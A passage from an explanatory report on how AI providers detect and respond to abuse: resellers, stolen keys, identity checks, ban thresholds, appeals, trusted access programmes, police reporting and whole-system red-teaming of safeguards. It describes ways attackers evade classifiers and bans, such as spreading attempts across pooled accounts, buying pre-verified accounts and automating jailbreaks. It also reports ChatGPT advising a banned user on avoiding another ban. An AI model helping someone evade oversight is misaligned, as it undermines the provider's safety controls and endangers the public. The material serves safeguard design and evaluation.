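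Free credits help explain resellers' low prices. The reseller with 881 users said it pooled accounts with bonus credit, such as the $100 that Amazon offered new cloud customers, and charged 5% to 15% of the official price. At those rates, $100 of credit brings in $5 to $15. Phone verification costs a few cents, so a new account can be profitable even after other sign-up costs. Giving credits only after a customer has paid for some use would make this business less attractive, but honest new customers would lose their free trial.

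A reseller makes account history much less useful because it mixes many people's requests in each account and spreads each person's requests across many accounts. Suppose an attacker makes ten attempts through a pool of 5,380 accounts, the number in the Moonshot case, and the reseller picks an account at random for each one. The chance that any account receives two of the attempts is about 0.8%. All ten attempts may be flagged without any account coming close to a ten-flag limit.

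If a provider flags and suspends a relay account because of one person's requests, everyone else who depends on the account also loses access. Some of them, like Moonshot's customers, may not know they are using Claude. Resellers can also read everything that passes through them and may sell it, so customers who use them to save money may be exposing confidential work.

An account that changes language and subject every few minutes, around the clock, may belong to a reseller or to an honest company whose app has customers all over the world. An honest company can attach safety identifiers to its requests, which help the provider tell the two apart by showing that different people are behind the traffic. A reseller could invent identifiers, but it would have to keep each one consistent with a plausible person's behaviour, and the provider could still ask the company behind the account to explain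 its business.

### Stolen keys

A stolen API key gives an attacker access to an account with a real company's name, payment record and history. The company gets the bill for the attacker's requests, and any flags they trigger go on its account. If the attacker uses several stolen keys from one server, a program that links accounts by shared network will also link the victims to each other.

Anthropic describes criminals it suspects of belonging to ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and demanding a ransom. They stole AI keys during several break-ins and used one for roughly three weeks to break into a French retail chain and probe an identity service, among other things. One member of the group had also downloaded 1.8 million Android apps to search for passwords and keys that programmers had left in the code. Even if programmers rarely make this mistake, searching that many apps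 produces a steady supply of passwords and keys.

When a provider finds such a key, it first has to separate the thief's requests from the owner's. A sudden change in what the key is used for helps distinguish them, especially if the new requests come from an unfamiliar network while the old traffic continues unchanged. The provider can then disable the key without closing the company's account, and remove the flags the thief triggered from the account's score.

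Okta recommends replacing permanent keys with access tokens that expire after a short time. If a token lasts an hour, a thief who copies it has at most an hour to use it. Short-lived tokens would have made three weeks of use much harder, but the customer's software still needs a secret to request new tokens, and a thief who finds that secret can request them too. Okta sells products that support this approach, which is a reason to discount its enthusiasm somewhat, but limiting the life of a credential is still sensible.

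### Identity verification

Identity verification is meant to tie an account to a real person. A provider can require it from everyone at sign-up, or only from people whose accounts look suspicious. Okta reports that in April 2026 Anthropic said it would check some new accounts through a company called Persona, which asks for a government ID and a live selfie. Anthropic can also demand proof of identity later, for example when someone appears to be reselling Claude or using it from a country Anthropic doesn't serve. It bans accounts whose owners don't provide that proof.

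Checking everyone inconveniences honest users and drives some away. Suppose a service has 100,000 honest sign-ups, each check takes three minutes, and 2% of people give up because they have no suitable document or don't want to share one. The checks take 5,000 hours of people's time and turn away 2,000 customers. If the service checks only 500 suspicious accounts, 400 of which are honest, it loses about eight of those customers. But an attacker can then use each account until it looks suspicious, so under the ten-flag rule he still gets his ten attempts.

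Identity checks can also put honest users' privacy at risk. A journalist or dissident may have good reasons not to tell an American company who they are, and if a copy of someone's passport is stolen, the passport is harder to replace than a password. The provider also has to keep some record of each document or face to detect when the same person has verified 100 accounts. Deleting everything after the check protects honest users better, but makes it easier to reuse one identity across many accounts.

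Criminals can avoid identity checks by buying accounts that have already passed them. DomainTools found a shop offering TikTok accounts that had passed China's real-name check for about $3.20 each, less than the average price of a Japanese phone verification. A live selfie is probably harder to fake than a form with a stolen ID number, but the owner can still sell the account after taking the selfie, or a thief can take it over later. DomainTools advises providers to watch for accounts that appear in a new region on a new device and immediately get a new recovery email address. Asking for another selfie at that point would catch some of these sales and thefts.

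Okta suggests passkeys as a cheaper obstacle. A passkey is a login secret that a phone, computer or security key stores and uses in place of a password. Okta argues that passkeys would make mass registration uneconomical, and says it hasn't seen them in any sign-up fraud it tracks. That may be partly because few services require them at sign-up, which gives fraudsters little reason to adapt. A passkey also doesn't identify anyone, and one person can create several.

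Verifying organisations is harder still, because a legally registered company can exist only to hide its owner. Anthropic has tightened its checks on educational accounts, security research programmes and startups, which fraudsters most often used to set up accounts. It also says that MiniMax created a shell company to resell access to Anthropic's and OpenAI's models and collect the conversations. The shell company had no obvious connection to MiniMax, so its registration papers would probably not have revealed who controlled it.

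## Choosing a response: slow, verify, suspend or ban

A provider may have a suspicion score for an account, a list of linked accounts and perhaps a copy of the owner's passport, but it still has to decide how to respond. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* allows the company to warn users it suspects, or to throttle, limit, suspend or end their access. Providers can also act without the suspect noticing, or go to the police.

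### The range of responses

| Response | Evidence that justifies it | What it tells an adversary | Cost to an innocent customer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra screening | One flag or a few weak signals | Usually nothing | Slightly slower answers |
| Slower service | Several refusals in a short time | Someone is counting refusals | Waiting, and trouble for software that needs quick answers |
| Weaker model | Sensitive requests from an unverified account | Little, unless he notices worse answers | Worse answers |
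| Warning | Repeated flags that a second check supports | Which behaviour the provider noticed | Some worry |
| Identity check | Signs of reselling or links to banned accounts | The provider suspects this account | Loss of privacy, and of access if he has no suitable document |
| Suspension | A probable serious violation that may continue | The provider has caught this account | Days of lost work |
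| Ban on an account | Confirmed serious or repeated abuse | He needs a new account and perhaps new methods | Loss of the service and possibly of stored work |
| Ban on an organisation | Managers took part or ignored warnings | He needs a new organisation | Every colleague loses access |
| Report to the authorities | A credible danger to people, or a legal duty | Nothing until the authorities act | A police visit or an investigation |

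Mild responses can rest on weak evidence because they are easy to undo. For example, the provider could apply extra screening by sending all of an account's exchanges, instead of the usual 5% or 10%, to its more accurate classifier. If the flags were mistakes, that classifier will probably show it, and the provider won't need to tell the customer.

Sending risky questions to a weaker model limits what an abuser can gain while still giving everyone an answer. When Claude Fable 5 launched in June 2026, Anthropic's safeguards sent questions in some areas, including biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, to an earlier Opus model. The launch drew a backlash from AI researchers once they learned of this, according to pharmaphorum's *Anthropic puts life sciences at heart of new AI model*. Their annoyance is understandable, since a scientist who doesn't know about the switch may trust an answer too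 much. The provider loses little by disclosing the switch, because an attacker can often spot the drop in quality anyway.

Explaining a block also helps honest customers. In *I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*, Helton describes how Anthropic's programming tool refused one of his requests. The error message included the kind of content that had triggered the block, a link to a form for requesting an exemption and a suggestion to use an older model if the refusals continued. Anthropic approved him a few days after he applied. An attacker would have learned from the same message which rule he had broken, but could probably have guessed that from his own request.

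Suspensions can reveal more, because they may depend on signals the attacker didn't know the provider was watching. A random delay makes them harder to interpret. If an attacker sends 50 requests a day and the provider waits up to two weeks before suspending him, any one of as many as 700 requests could be the cause. Waiting is acceptable only if the provider's classifiers keep blocking harmful requests in the meantime.

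A ban can also extend beyond the user's own account. Anthropic forbids banned users from returning through a different account and forbids other customers from giving them access. A freelance programmer banned by mistake may therefore be unable to use Claude at any of his clients' offices.

### A threshold with invented costs

Suppose a wrongful ban costs $2,000, counting the customer's lost work, the time spent on an appeal and the provider's lost revenue. An abuser whom the provider leaves alone does $20,000 of harm. If p is the probability that an account belongs to an abuser, and a ban prevents a share e of the harm, a ban is worthwhile when:

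p × e × $20,000 > (1 − p) × $2,000

If a ban ended the abuse completely, e would be 1 and the provider should ban any account with p above about 9%. But many abusers come back with a new account. If bans prevent only half the harm, the threshold rises to about 17%. Providers need stronger evidence for a ban when new accounts are easier to open, because the ban prevents less harm while a wrongly banned customer loses just as much.

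In the earlier example with the security teachers, only ten of the 172 accounts with at least three flags in a day belonged to attackers. That share, about 6%, is too low to justify a ban, but an identity check requires much less evidence. If a check costs an honest customer $50 on average and prevents 20% of the harm, it is worthwhile when more than about 1% of the accounts checked belong to attackers.

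The provider could also pay $20 per account for a person to read the exchanges before deciding on a ban. Suppose the reviewers recognise nine of the ten attackers and mistakenly ban eight honest customers:

| Response to all 172 accounts | Cost to honest customers | Cost of review | Remaining harm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $0 | $0 | $200,000 | $200,000 |
| Identity check | $8,100 | $0 | $160,000 | $168,100 |
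| Immediate ban | $324,000 | $0 | $100,000 | $424,000 |
| Review, then ban | $16,000 | $3,440 | $110,000 | $129,440 |

Banning everyone is worse than doing nothing, while a review takes little effort and brings a benefit many times greater. If the service had no security teachers, 10 of the 12 accounts with three flags would belong to attackers, and an immediate ban would make sense.

The threshold is much lower when the possible harm is extreme. If a missed abuser costs $10 million and a ban prevents half the harm, the threshold falls to about one in 2,500. The provider would then ban everyone at their first flag, including almost 5,000 honest customers a day in the same example. But the classifier already blocks most of what a weapon-maker asks for, so e should include only the additional harm that the ban prevents. If this is 1% of the total, the threshold is about one in 50, and a single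 flag isn't enough to justify a ban.

Most of the harm from these mistakes falls on people other than the provider. A provider that bans a customer paying $20 a month loses $240 a year, even if the customer's business depends on the service, and it may lose nothing when someone is scammed. A provider that considers only its own losses will therefore care too little about both kinds of mistake.

### Ban and appeal figures

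Anthropic (2026) reports 11.4 million account bans for January to June 2026 on its transparency page. In its January update, Anthropic (2026) reported 1.45 million for July to December 2025.

| | July–December 2025 | January–June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Banned accounts | 1.45 million | 11.4 million |
| Appeals | 52,000 | 398,000 |
| Successful appeals | 1,700 | 42,000 |
| Appeals as a share of bans | 3.6% | 3.5% |
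| Successful appeals as a share of appeals | 3.3% | 10.6% |

The 10.6% error rate among appeals may not hold for all of Anthropic's bans, because the people who appeal are a small and unusual group. An honest customer who needs the service has a strong reason to appeal, while an operator with 5,000 disposable accounts has little reason to defend any of them. If all 11.4 million bans had the same error rate as the appeals, about 1.2 million would have been wrong.

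The 3.5% isn't an error rate either, because many people with a good case may never appeal. They may not know they can, or may find it easier to switch to a competitor. Successful appeals are also an imperfect count of mistakes, because a reviewer can wrongly reject an appeal or restore a correctly banned account as a second chance. If every successful appeal reversed a wrongful ban and there were no other wrongful bans, 0.37% of bans would have been wrong. The figures are consistent with anything from that rate to well over a million wrongful bans.

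Bans also rose almost eightfold while successful appeals rose about 25-fold. Anthropic's detection may have become less accurate, or its reviewers more generous, but we can't tell which from the totals. The totals also combine quite different offences, such as living in an unsupported country and building malware. Anthropic publishes separate reports on enforcement and complaints under the EU's Digital Services Act, but only for certain features of Claude.ai.

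A provider can estimate its error rate by having a second reviewer check a random sample of bans, including those that nobody appealed. If 30 of 1,000 are wrong, the true rate is probably between 2% and 4%. This takes far less work than reviewing the appeals. At ten minutes each, 398,000 appeals take about 66,000 hours, or six months' work for about 66 people.

A comparison with OpenAI or Google would be fair only if the companies counted the same things. A provider that blocks fraudulent sign-ups before they become accounts will report far fewer bans than one that allows the accounts and bans them a minute later, though both may be equally strict.

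### Bans that hit bystanders

Banning a whole organisation to stop one person also penalises everyone else in it. Suppose one employee in a company of 500 is certainly an abuser. Under the same invented costs, banning only him prevents $10,000 of harm. Banning the whole company prevents the same harm but costs the other 499 people a total of up to $998,000. Stronger evidence against him doesn't change this, because it isn't evidence against his colleagues.

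Before banning an organisation, a provider needs to know something about the organisation itself, for example that its managers ordered the abuse or ignored several warnings. OpenAI gives an organisation a week's notice before cutting it off, so the managers have a chance to find the culprit. This is easier if the organisation's requests carry safety identifiers.

A suspension can also cut users off from other products. In February 2026, Google restricted or suspended subscribers who had used its Gemini models through OpenClaw, an independent AI agent. Google cited "malicious usage" and a decline in the quality of its service. According to the OECD's *Google Restricts and Suspends AI Ultra and Antigravity Users*, some users also lost access to their wider Google accounts. An AI system wrote that summary for the OECD's incident database, so the claim should be read with some caution.

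If the summary is right, the penalty was too harsh for many of these people. Someone who loses a Google account may lose their email, documents and photos, and the address they need to reset passwords elsewhere. Some of the subscribers may have thought they were just using a service they had paid for. Google could have stopped the extra traffic by blocking OpenClaw's access and warning its users, and suspended only those who got around the block.

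### What a fair appeal needs

Customers can't defend themselves without knowing what they are accused of. The notice should give the rule, the approximate date and whether the problem was a request, a payment or a link to another account. It doesn't need to include the classifier's score or the exact signal, since those details would mostly help attackers. "You broke our terms" is too vague, especially for someone whose API key was stolen and who never saw the harmful requests.

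Someone other than the original reviewer should then read the actual exchanges. A reviewer who sees only the score and a summary tends to repeat any mistake the first reviewer made. The provider also has to keep the evidence until the appeal ends, even if it normally deletes conversations sooner. The appeal form has to work for people who can no longer log in.

The speed of appeals also matters, because a business that wins after two months may already have closed or moved to a competitor. A provider could answer paying organisations first, since a mistake against an organisation affects more people, but individuals would then wait longest. In less dangerous cases, the provider can let the customer keep using an ordinary model during the appeal.

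After a successful appeal, the provider should remove the mistaken flags from the account's score. Otherwise, the next false positive may bring the same customer back to the limit. The provider should also restore any accounts it banned only because they were linked to this one.

### Trusted access programmes

Penalties can't easily solve the security teacher's problem, because he will keep triggering flags as long as he does his job. A trusted access programme lets him prove who he is in advance and work under looser safeguards.

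Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026), which the company expanded in October, has three tiers:

| Tier | Who can apply | What it allows | Most users | Target time for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Organisations and individuals on paid plans | Analysing malware, responding to break-ins, confirming weaknesses | No default limit | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Organisations | Authorised break-in tests and writing code that exploits weaknesses | 75 | Two weeks, currently longer |
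| Specialized Access | Organisations | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids | 25 | None |

An individual must show a government photo ID and may also have to take a live selfie. An organisation also gives its legal name, address and registration number. For Red Team Access, a testing firm needs independent proof of its work, such as a professional accreditation or a recent credit in CVE, the public catalogue of software weaknesses. A smaller firm without such proof can qualify if it has existed for at least a year, has two certified testers and can show evidence of recent client work. Anthropic reviews applications for Specialized Access together with the US government.

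The programme loosens only the cyber safeguards. Biology classifiers stay in place, and some uses, including extortion and attacks that knock a service offline, remain forbidden in every tier. Approval covers only work on the customer's own systems, so a security firm has to apply again before it works for clients.

In return, customers generally have to let Anthropic retain their data and let its staff review automated flags. Some organisations are exempt from retention, and Anthropic plans to let others keep the records in cloud storage they control. For now, Defense Access also requires a new API key at least every seven days, so a stolen key soon stops working. From 15 December 2026, this tier won't allow API keys.

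Anthropic enforces some of these conditions against the whole organisation. If an organisation in one of the upper two tiers exceeds its user limit in Anthropic's developer console, all its workspaces lose the special access until the number falls back within the limit. Administrators count as users, so appointing one more could interrupt the work of 75 people.

OpenAI runs a similar scheme, *Trusted Access for Cyber*. In June 2026, before Astra, it gave verified defenders a version of GPT-5.5 with more precise safeguards. A smaller group could get GPT-5.5-Cyber for work such as authorised break-in tests. Individuals and organisations could apply, but they could not pass the access on to customers, and approval did not include zero data retention by default. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models* reports that the programme began in February with automated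 identity checks and that OpenAI added more tiers in April.

OpenAI's contract for organisations also makes the customer responsible for everything anyone does with its approved accounts and keys. If a third party brings a claim over use that breaks the terms, the customer has to cover OpenAI's costs, and the usual limits on the customer's liability don't apply. OpenAI can demand more documents at any time or end access without a refund.

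Anthropic developed an access programme for biology with the US government, as it announced in *Made with Fable 5.1*. Researchers can now apply through its Life Sciences Verification Program for the advanced capabilities of *Claude Mythos 5.2*, a model that Anthropic offers only to vetted life scientists and cyberdefenders. Anthropic had earlier said that some projects funded by its rare-disease research grants might get exemptions from the biology classifiers.

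Critics can fairly object that these programmes favour established institutions. VPN Central's *OpenAI expands cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber access for trusted organizations* lists Bank of America, BlackRock, Citi and Cisco among OpenAI's participants. A bank has lawyers to study an unlimited liability clause and can survive a claim that might bankrupt a three-person firm. Anthropic moves members of Project Glasswing, an earlier access scheme, into its highest tier without requiring a new approval for current models.

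There is a good reason for some of this. Attackers can copy context, so providers need evidence that attackers can't easily imitate, and an institution with a long public record has more of it. A criminal can register a company and wait a year, but finding two certified testers and a genuine client is harder. Still, being established doesn't guarantee approval. According to an earlier October version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026), the company is more cautious with organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers, and it considers whether a government could force an organisation to hand over its access.

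This doesn't justify every restriction. A testing firm can qualify for Red Team Access with a recent CVE credit, but an independent researcher with the same credit can get only Defense Access, a lower tier. The credit is about as hard for a firm to fake as for an individual. Anthropic could give these researchers Red Team Access with closer monitoring and a single seat, which would help many of the people who find serious weaknesses.

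### Reports to the authorities

Providers can report some crimes almost automatically because the evidence is so clear. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic sent 15,079 reports to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, an American clearing house. About 84% came from hash matching, which compares a file's digital fingerprint with those of known child abuse images, so a match leaves little doubt. Another 2,018 reports came from a classifier that looks for new material and is more likely to make mistakes.

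Talk of violence is much harder to judge, because people also write crime novels, make bad jokes and describe frightening thoughts they will never act on. In June 2025, OpenAI's automated system detected an account with violent content. OpenAI staff reviewed the case and banned the account but did not tell the police. On 10 February 2026, the account's owner killed eight people and then herself in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia, Canada.

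OpenAI has confirmed that it banned the account and decided not to report it. In a letter to the Canadian government, O’Leary (2026), the company's vice president for global policy, wrote that staff had found no "credible and imminent planning" in the account. She also confirmed that the shooter had used a second ChatGPT account. OpenAI has a system for recognising banned users who return, but it discovered the second account only after the police had named the shooter.

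OpenAI said it set a high threshold because needless reports can hurt people. It told CityNews in *Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT account banned in 2025 for references to violence* (2026) that an unannounced police visit can be distressing and that reports also raise privacy concerns. About a dozen employees debated what to do in this case, and some urged leaders to warn the police, according to a Wall Street Journal story relayed in UNN's *New details emerge in the Tumbler Ridge mass murder case*. Bond (2026), in *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*, describes lawsuits alleging that OpenAI's global affairs team overruled those recommendations. OpenAI denies this.

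OpenAI has since loosened its criteria for reporting users. A user no longer needs to have discussed the target, means and timing of an attack, and mental health and behavioural experts help assess difficult cases. O'Leary wrote that OpenAI would report the June 2025 account if it discovered the account today. AP's *OpenAI says Canada mass shooter evaded ban with second ChatGPT account* (2026) reports that David Eby, the premier of British Columbia, called this "cold comfort" for the families.

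Looser criteria will also bring many more innocent people to the attention of the police. Suppose reviewers see 5,000 accounts with violent content in a month, and five of the owners would really attack someone. A strict rule might select 50 accounts, two of which belong to future attackers. A looser one might select 500 and include four of the five. The looser rule gives the police a chance to stop two more attacks, but it also leads to reports on 448 more people who would never have hurt anyone. Many people would accept that, but only if the police respond carefully and have time to look into 500 reports.

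Nobody knows whether a report would have prevented the Tumbler Ridge shooting. The police already knew of the shooter's mental health problems from earlier contacts, though they didn't know what she had written to ChatGPT.

The second account is a separate failure. *Report details disturbing ways ChatGPT aided the Tumbler Ridge shooter* (MobileSyrup, September 2026) describes an investigation that reported ChatGPT itself had given her tips on avoiding another ban. The Canadian government said the findings raised "serious questions" about OpenAI (Vennavally-Rao, 2026, *Ottawa says Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT report raises ‘serious questions’ about OpenAI*).

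A provider that bans someone over violence without telling the police loses its best way of seeing what that person does next, so it has good reason to search harder for new accounts than it would after a ban for spam. If it finds one, reviewers should see both accounts together, because someone who returns to the same subject after a ban is more worrying than either account alone would suggest.

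## Red-teaming the whole system

A provider with classifiers, refusal limits, account scores and bans still has to find out whether they are enough together, which testing the classifier alone can't show. Suppose the classifier catches 95% of attempts and the provider closes each account at its tenth flag. An attacker then needs about 20 attempts for each answer and collects about 19 flags, so he uses up roughly two accounts per answer. If a new account takes him five hours to get, each answer takes almost ten hours. If a new account takes ten minutes, the same classifier delays him only about 20 minutes per answer.

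The 95% also depends on who is attacking. In *STACK*, McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2025) tested safeguards they had built at FAR.AI, a non-profit research organisation. Attacks in standard tests succeeded 0% of the time, but a purpose-built attack succeeded 71% of the time.

Some weaknesses are outside the classifier. The law firm Burges Salmon reports that the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that carries out tasks on a computer, and found two flaws. In certain conditions, they let an attacker take control of a user's session and impersonate the user. No test of harmful requests and answers would have found these flaws, which OpenAI fixed within one business day.

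A better measure is how much effort a forbidden answer costs when every layer is active.

### Stating the claim and choosing the adversary

The UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation*, published in February 2025, recommends that developers state what their safeguards must achieve, describe them, gather evidence that they work, plan regular reassessments, and decide whether the evidence and the plan are good enough. The description should cover safeguards that stop users from getting harmful help, safeguards that keep dangerous people out, and work that keeps both effective. Account bans belong to the second group, so a test that covers only refusals and classifiers leaves out some of the safeguards.

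In May 2025, Clymer and colleagues, some of whom work at the institute, wrote a safety case to show how a developer might follow these steps. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Their main claim, which testers can check, is that the harm the assistant is expected to add in one class of risk stays below a set limit.

The claim depends on three others. First, the assistant must add little risk in this class except by helping novices along one route, such as making one kind of weapon. Second, the safeguards must keep the risk from that route below the limit. Third, the developer must keep the safeguards in place for as long as it offers the assistant. The first condition is easy to overlook, but if the assistant also helps trained scientists, a test designed around novices doesn't measure that risk.

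Clymer and colleagues count only novices who spend more than two weeks trying to cause large-scale harm. This excludes people who ask one alarming question out of curiosity and anyone who could do serious damage in an afternoon.

### Building the set of requests

Experts on the threat then write requests for the help such a novice would need. The set should cover each stage of the project in realistic proportions. If half of a novice's questions would be about obtaining materials, a set limited to the final design would leave those questions untested.

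A developer can't test every route to harm. For a broad category such as malware, Clymer and colleagues suggest choosing tasks that are particularly easy or particularly close to legitimate work. If attackers can't get help with those, they probably can't get help with the rest. If the real requests are too dangerous to show to the testers, the developer can use safer substitutes, but it has to show that its safeguards refuse them about as thoroughly as the real ones. It should also hide the test requests from the people who build the safeguards, who might otherwise block those requests and little else.

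In FAR.AI's tests of commercial models, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026, *AI Security Leaderboard*) also tried to avoid requests that look harmful only because the asker states a harmful purpose. A question about getting a gun to shoot a crowd, for example, becomes an ordinary question about getting a gun once the asker leaves out the crowd. A safeguard that blocks the first version has mostly detected the stated purpose, which a real attacker wouldn't reveal. The researchers had outside experts check whether each of 180 technical requests could be reworded to look harmless. The experts agreed less often on chemistry and explosives, where the same procedures have more industrial uses.

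### Recruiting and paying the team

Clymer and colleagues propose two groups of testers. Contractors with a record of getting past safeguards receive a flat wage and a bonus that grows with the risk they demonstrate. Members of the public can join through a bounty programme that pays only for results. None of the testers should own shares in the developer, because a successful attack might delay a launch and lower the share price.

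Testers also get bored, and the proposed remedy is to drop contractors who do much worse than the others. This keeps people working, but it may also remove someone whose unusual approach hasn't worked yet, and Clymer and colleagues rightly want a varied team. Running a bounty programme alongside the contractors partly makes up for this.

The red team needs at least the resources and information that a novice would have. Testers can reword or split a request, use other AI models, hire online workers and buy jailbreaks on the black market. They can also make the requests in any order, although a real novice would need certain answers before others. This makes the test easier than the real task, so it is more likely to underestimate the effort a novice would need than to overestimate it, which is the safer error for a safety claim.

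The developer also has to decide how much to tell testers about the right answers. A novice can't easily tell whether an answer is correct and may lose weeks acting on a bad one. The most realistic test would keep testers equally ignorant and penalise them heavily for each wrong submission. Clymer and colleagues instead let testers submit up to about once every five minutes and see a score each time. This again makes the task easier, but the method still works less well when testers already know the answers from an earlier round.

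### Recording answers against time

For each tester, the developer plots requests fulfilled against time spent evading the safeguards. An answer scores from 0, for no help, to 1, for as much help as the model would give without safeguards.

Records of both the time spent and the successes contain errors. In the tests of Constitutional Classifiers++, for example, Cunningham and colleagues relied on participants' own reports of how long they had spent. Grading is also difficult at scale. Timm and colleagues compared their automatic graders with people on 600 answers and found that the graders missed 23.6% of the real successes and wrongly counted 2.3% of the failures as successes. A count of jailbreaks from such a test is therefore probably too low.

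The developer also has to extend the curves past the end of the test. If each contractor worked for 40 hours and a determined novice might spend 140, the developer has to guess at the last 100 hours.

### Why bans need a separate test

If the provider bans its testers as it would anyone else, they spend paid hours opening new accounts and have less time to look for jailbreaks. The results also become more erratic, because a few unlucky bans can ruin a week of testing. The AI Security Institute's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* says that testing all safeguards at once is often impractical, so it favours measuring some of them separately and combining the results.

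In the main test, the provider therefore leaves the testers' accounts open. Each time a tester would have lost his account, the provider tells him and adds a penalty to his recorded time. The penalty worsens his results and reduces his bonus, so he still has a reason to avoid flags.

A second team measures how large the penalty should be by trying to get back in after a ban, past whatever identity checks the provider uses, and recording how long it takes. The team can't use stolen passports or hacked accounts, so experts have to estimate how much time those would save. The provider has to repeat this test only when its sign-up checks change, and part of the answer may already be in published research on account prices.

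An average can be misleading here, because people get faster at returning after a ban. Someone might need 19 hours to get back in the first time and three hours each time after that. He would then spend 40 hours getting around eight bans, or five hours per ban. If the second team tests only first returns, the provider will assume 19 hours per ban and estimate a total of 152 hours, almost four times the actual figure.

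Adding the two results also ignores how the layers affect each other. If the provider recognises a returning attacker and watches his new account more closely, it may ban that account after three flags instead of ten. The main test, which treats every account as his first, would then predict too few bans. A small trial with real bans could check for this without taking most of the testers' time.

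### Turning hours into risk

Clymer and colleagues offer an "uplift model" for cases where comparing the hours spent on evasion with the time saved doesn't settle whether novices will give up. The model estimates how much harm an assistant adds in a year by comparing three situations: no assistant ("none"), an assistant without safeguards ("pre") and the same assistant with them ("post").

| Symbol | Meaning |
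|---|---|
| U | Expected harm per year that the guarded assistant adds |
| R(none), R(pre), R(post) | Expected harm per year in each situation |
| a | Expected number of attempts per year |
| D | Expected damage from a successful attempt |
| T | Time that an attacker is willing to invest |
| f_T(t) | Probability density of T, which describes how common each amount of time is |
| p_none(t), p_pre(t), p_post(t) | Chance that an attempt of length t succeeds in each situation |
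| r | Number of requests answered so far |
| Q | Requests a novice makes per day with the unguarded assistant |
| E(r) | Total time spent evading safeguards to get r requests answered |

The added harm is the difference between two of these risks:

U = R(post) − R(none)

Each risk is the number of attempts, times the damage from a success, times the average chance of success:

R(post) = a × D × ∫ p_post(t) f_T(t) dt

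The integral covers all attempt lengths from zero upwards. R(none) has the same form, with p_none in place of p_post. Clymer and colleagues print p_pre in their formula for R(none), which must be a misprint, because their definitions require p_none. With p_pre, R(none) would equal the risk from an assistant with no safeguards. Since safeguards can only slow an attacker down in this model, U could then never be above zero, and every assistant would pass.

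The results of the red-teaming enter through one more equation:

p_post(r/Q + E(r)) = p_pre(r/Q)

Without safeguards, an attacker needs r/Q days to make r requests, which give some chance of success. Safeguards add E(r) days to the time needed to reach the same chance with the same number of requests.

Suppose a project takes 300 requests and a novice makes 10 a day, so he needs 30 days with the unguarded assistant. With safeguards, he spends 20 minutes per request on evasion, or 100 hours. He also loses eight accounts and needs five hours to replace each, which adds 40 hours. The extra 140 hours equal 17.5 eight-hour days, so the project now takes 47.5 days. If he had a 2% chance of success after 30 days without safeguards, he now needs 47.5 days to reach the same chance.

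Whether 17.5 days matters depends on how long people are willing to keep trying. The next table uses invented numbers and assumes that evasion time grows in proportion to the number of requests. For each working day after the first ten, the chance of success rises by 0.02 percentage points with no assistant and by 0.1 points with an unguarded one.

| Days the novice will spend | Share of attempts | Success with no assistant | Success with unguarded assistant | Success with guarded assistant |
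|---|---|---|---|---|
| 19 | 60% | 0.18% | 0.9% | 0.2% |
| 38 | 30% | 0.56% | 2.8% | 1.4% |
| 95 | 10% | 1.7% | 8.5% | 5.0% |

If there are ten attempts a year and each success causes $100 million of damage, the assistant adds about $17.8 million of expected harm a year without safeguards and about $5.9 million with them, a reduction of two thirds. The safeguards make the assistant almost useless to people who give up after 19 days, but more than half of the remaining harm comes from the most patient tenth of attackers. The result depends heavily on how many such people there are, which experts have to guess.

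The same numbers also reveal what the bans contribute:

| Time to return after each ban | Harm the guarded assistant adds per year |
|---|---|
| 10 minutes | $8.3 million |
| 5 hours | $5.9 million |
| 20 hours | $2.7 million |

The last figure assumes that nobody does worse with a guarded assistant than with none. Banning people who can return in ten minutes is hardly better than never banning anyone. If the limit in the safety case were $5 million, this provider would fail with its present sign-up checks but pass with the same classifier if each return took 20 hours.

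### Where the assumptions fail

Clymer and colleagues admit that some of the model's assumptions are false, but argue that a developer can choose numbers so that the errors make the estimated risk too high. This is easier for some assumptions than for others.

The model counts only the attacker's time, but money can replace much of that time. Someone who buys eight accounts for $5 each spends $40 and saves most of the 40 hours. Computers can also replace the attacker's time. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes how the AI Security Institute's testers used their own program to send an AI system thousands of questions and prompts until it gave them a recipe for something lethal. If the program runs overnight, most of the "time spent evading safeguards" requires no work from the attacker. A useful test should therefore report working hours, money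 and accounts lost separately before combining them.

Measuring safeguards by the time they add may also miss one of their benefits. In the earlier tests of Claude Opus 4, two jailbreaks made the model's answers to hard questions much worse. If that were typical, an estimate based on time alone would overstate the help that attackers get. But Timm and colleagues cite newer research in which this loss disappears as models become more capable, so providers shouldn't count on it.

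The model also assumes that attempts are independent. This assumption has limited effect on the expected harm, since the average number of successes is the same whether they come separately or all at once. A bigger problem is that attackers share what they find. The 100 hours in the example might be 20 minutes for each request, or 90 hours to find a universal jailbreak and two minutes for each request after that. The total is the same for the first attacker, but anyone who gets a copy of the jailbreak needs only ten hours plus the time lost to bans.

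A 10% chance that a jailbreak makes the safeguards useless for a whole year raises the expected harm in the example from $5.9 million to $7.1 million. An expected value like this can make a rare but terrible year look acceptable.

The estimate uses the same number of attempts in all three situations, which is probably wrong. People who would never have tried alone may try with an expert assistant. If the guarded assistant raised the number of attempts from 10 to 15, it would add about $11.1 million a year, almost twice the original estimate.

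A team of testers may also fail to represent the attackers, even if each tester is more skilled than a typical novice. Suppose one person in 100 would think of a particular quick way past the safeguards. There is an 82% chance that nobody on a team of 20 would think of it, but about ten of 1,000 attackers would. Giving the same 20 testers more hours won't necessarily help.

The method works worst for harms that need only a few requests. If evasion takes 20 minutes per request, three requests add an hour to the attacker's work, and he may well finish before his first ban. A provider could raise that time to ten hours per request and still add less than four working days. Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that their argument is hard to make in such cases and where the harm comes too quickly for the developer to react. Hacking often fits that description better than weapons research does.

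Another problem with the "none" situation is that attackers can use another company's model. If a rival's assistant is easy to jailbreak, p_none is already high, and a well-guarded assistant may add almost nothing to it. That correctly estimates what one company adds. But if two companies each treat the other's weak assistant as part of the background, both can report a small uplift even though novices get plenty of help from either.

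### What outside testers have found

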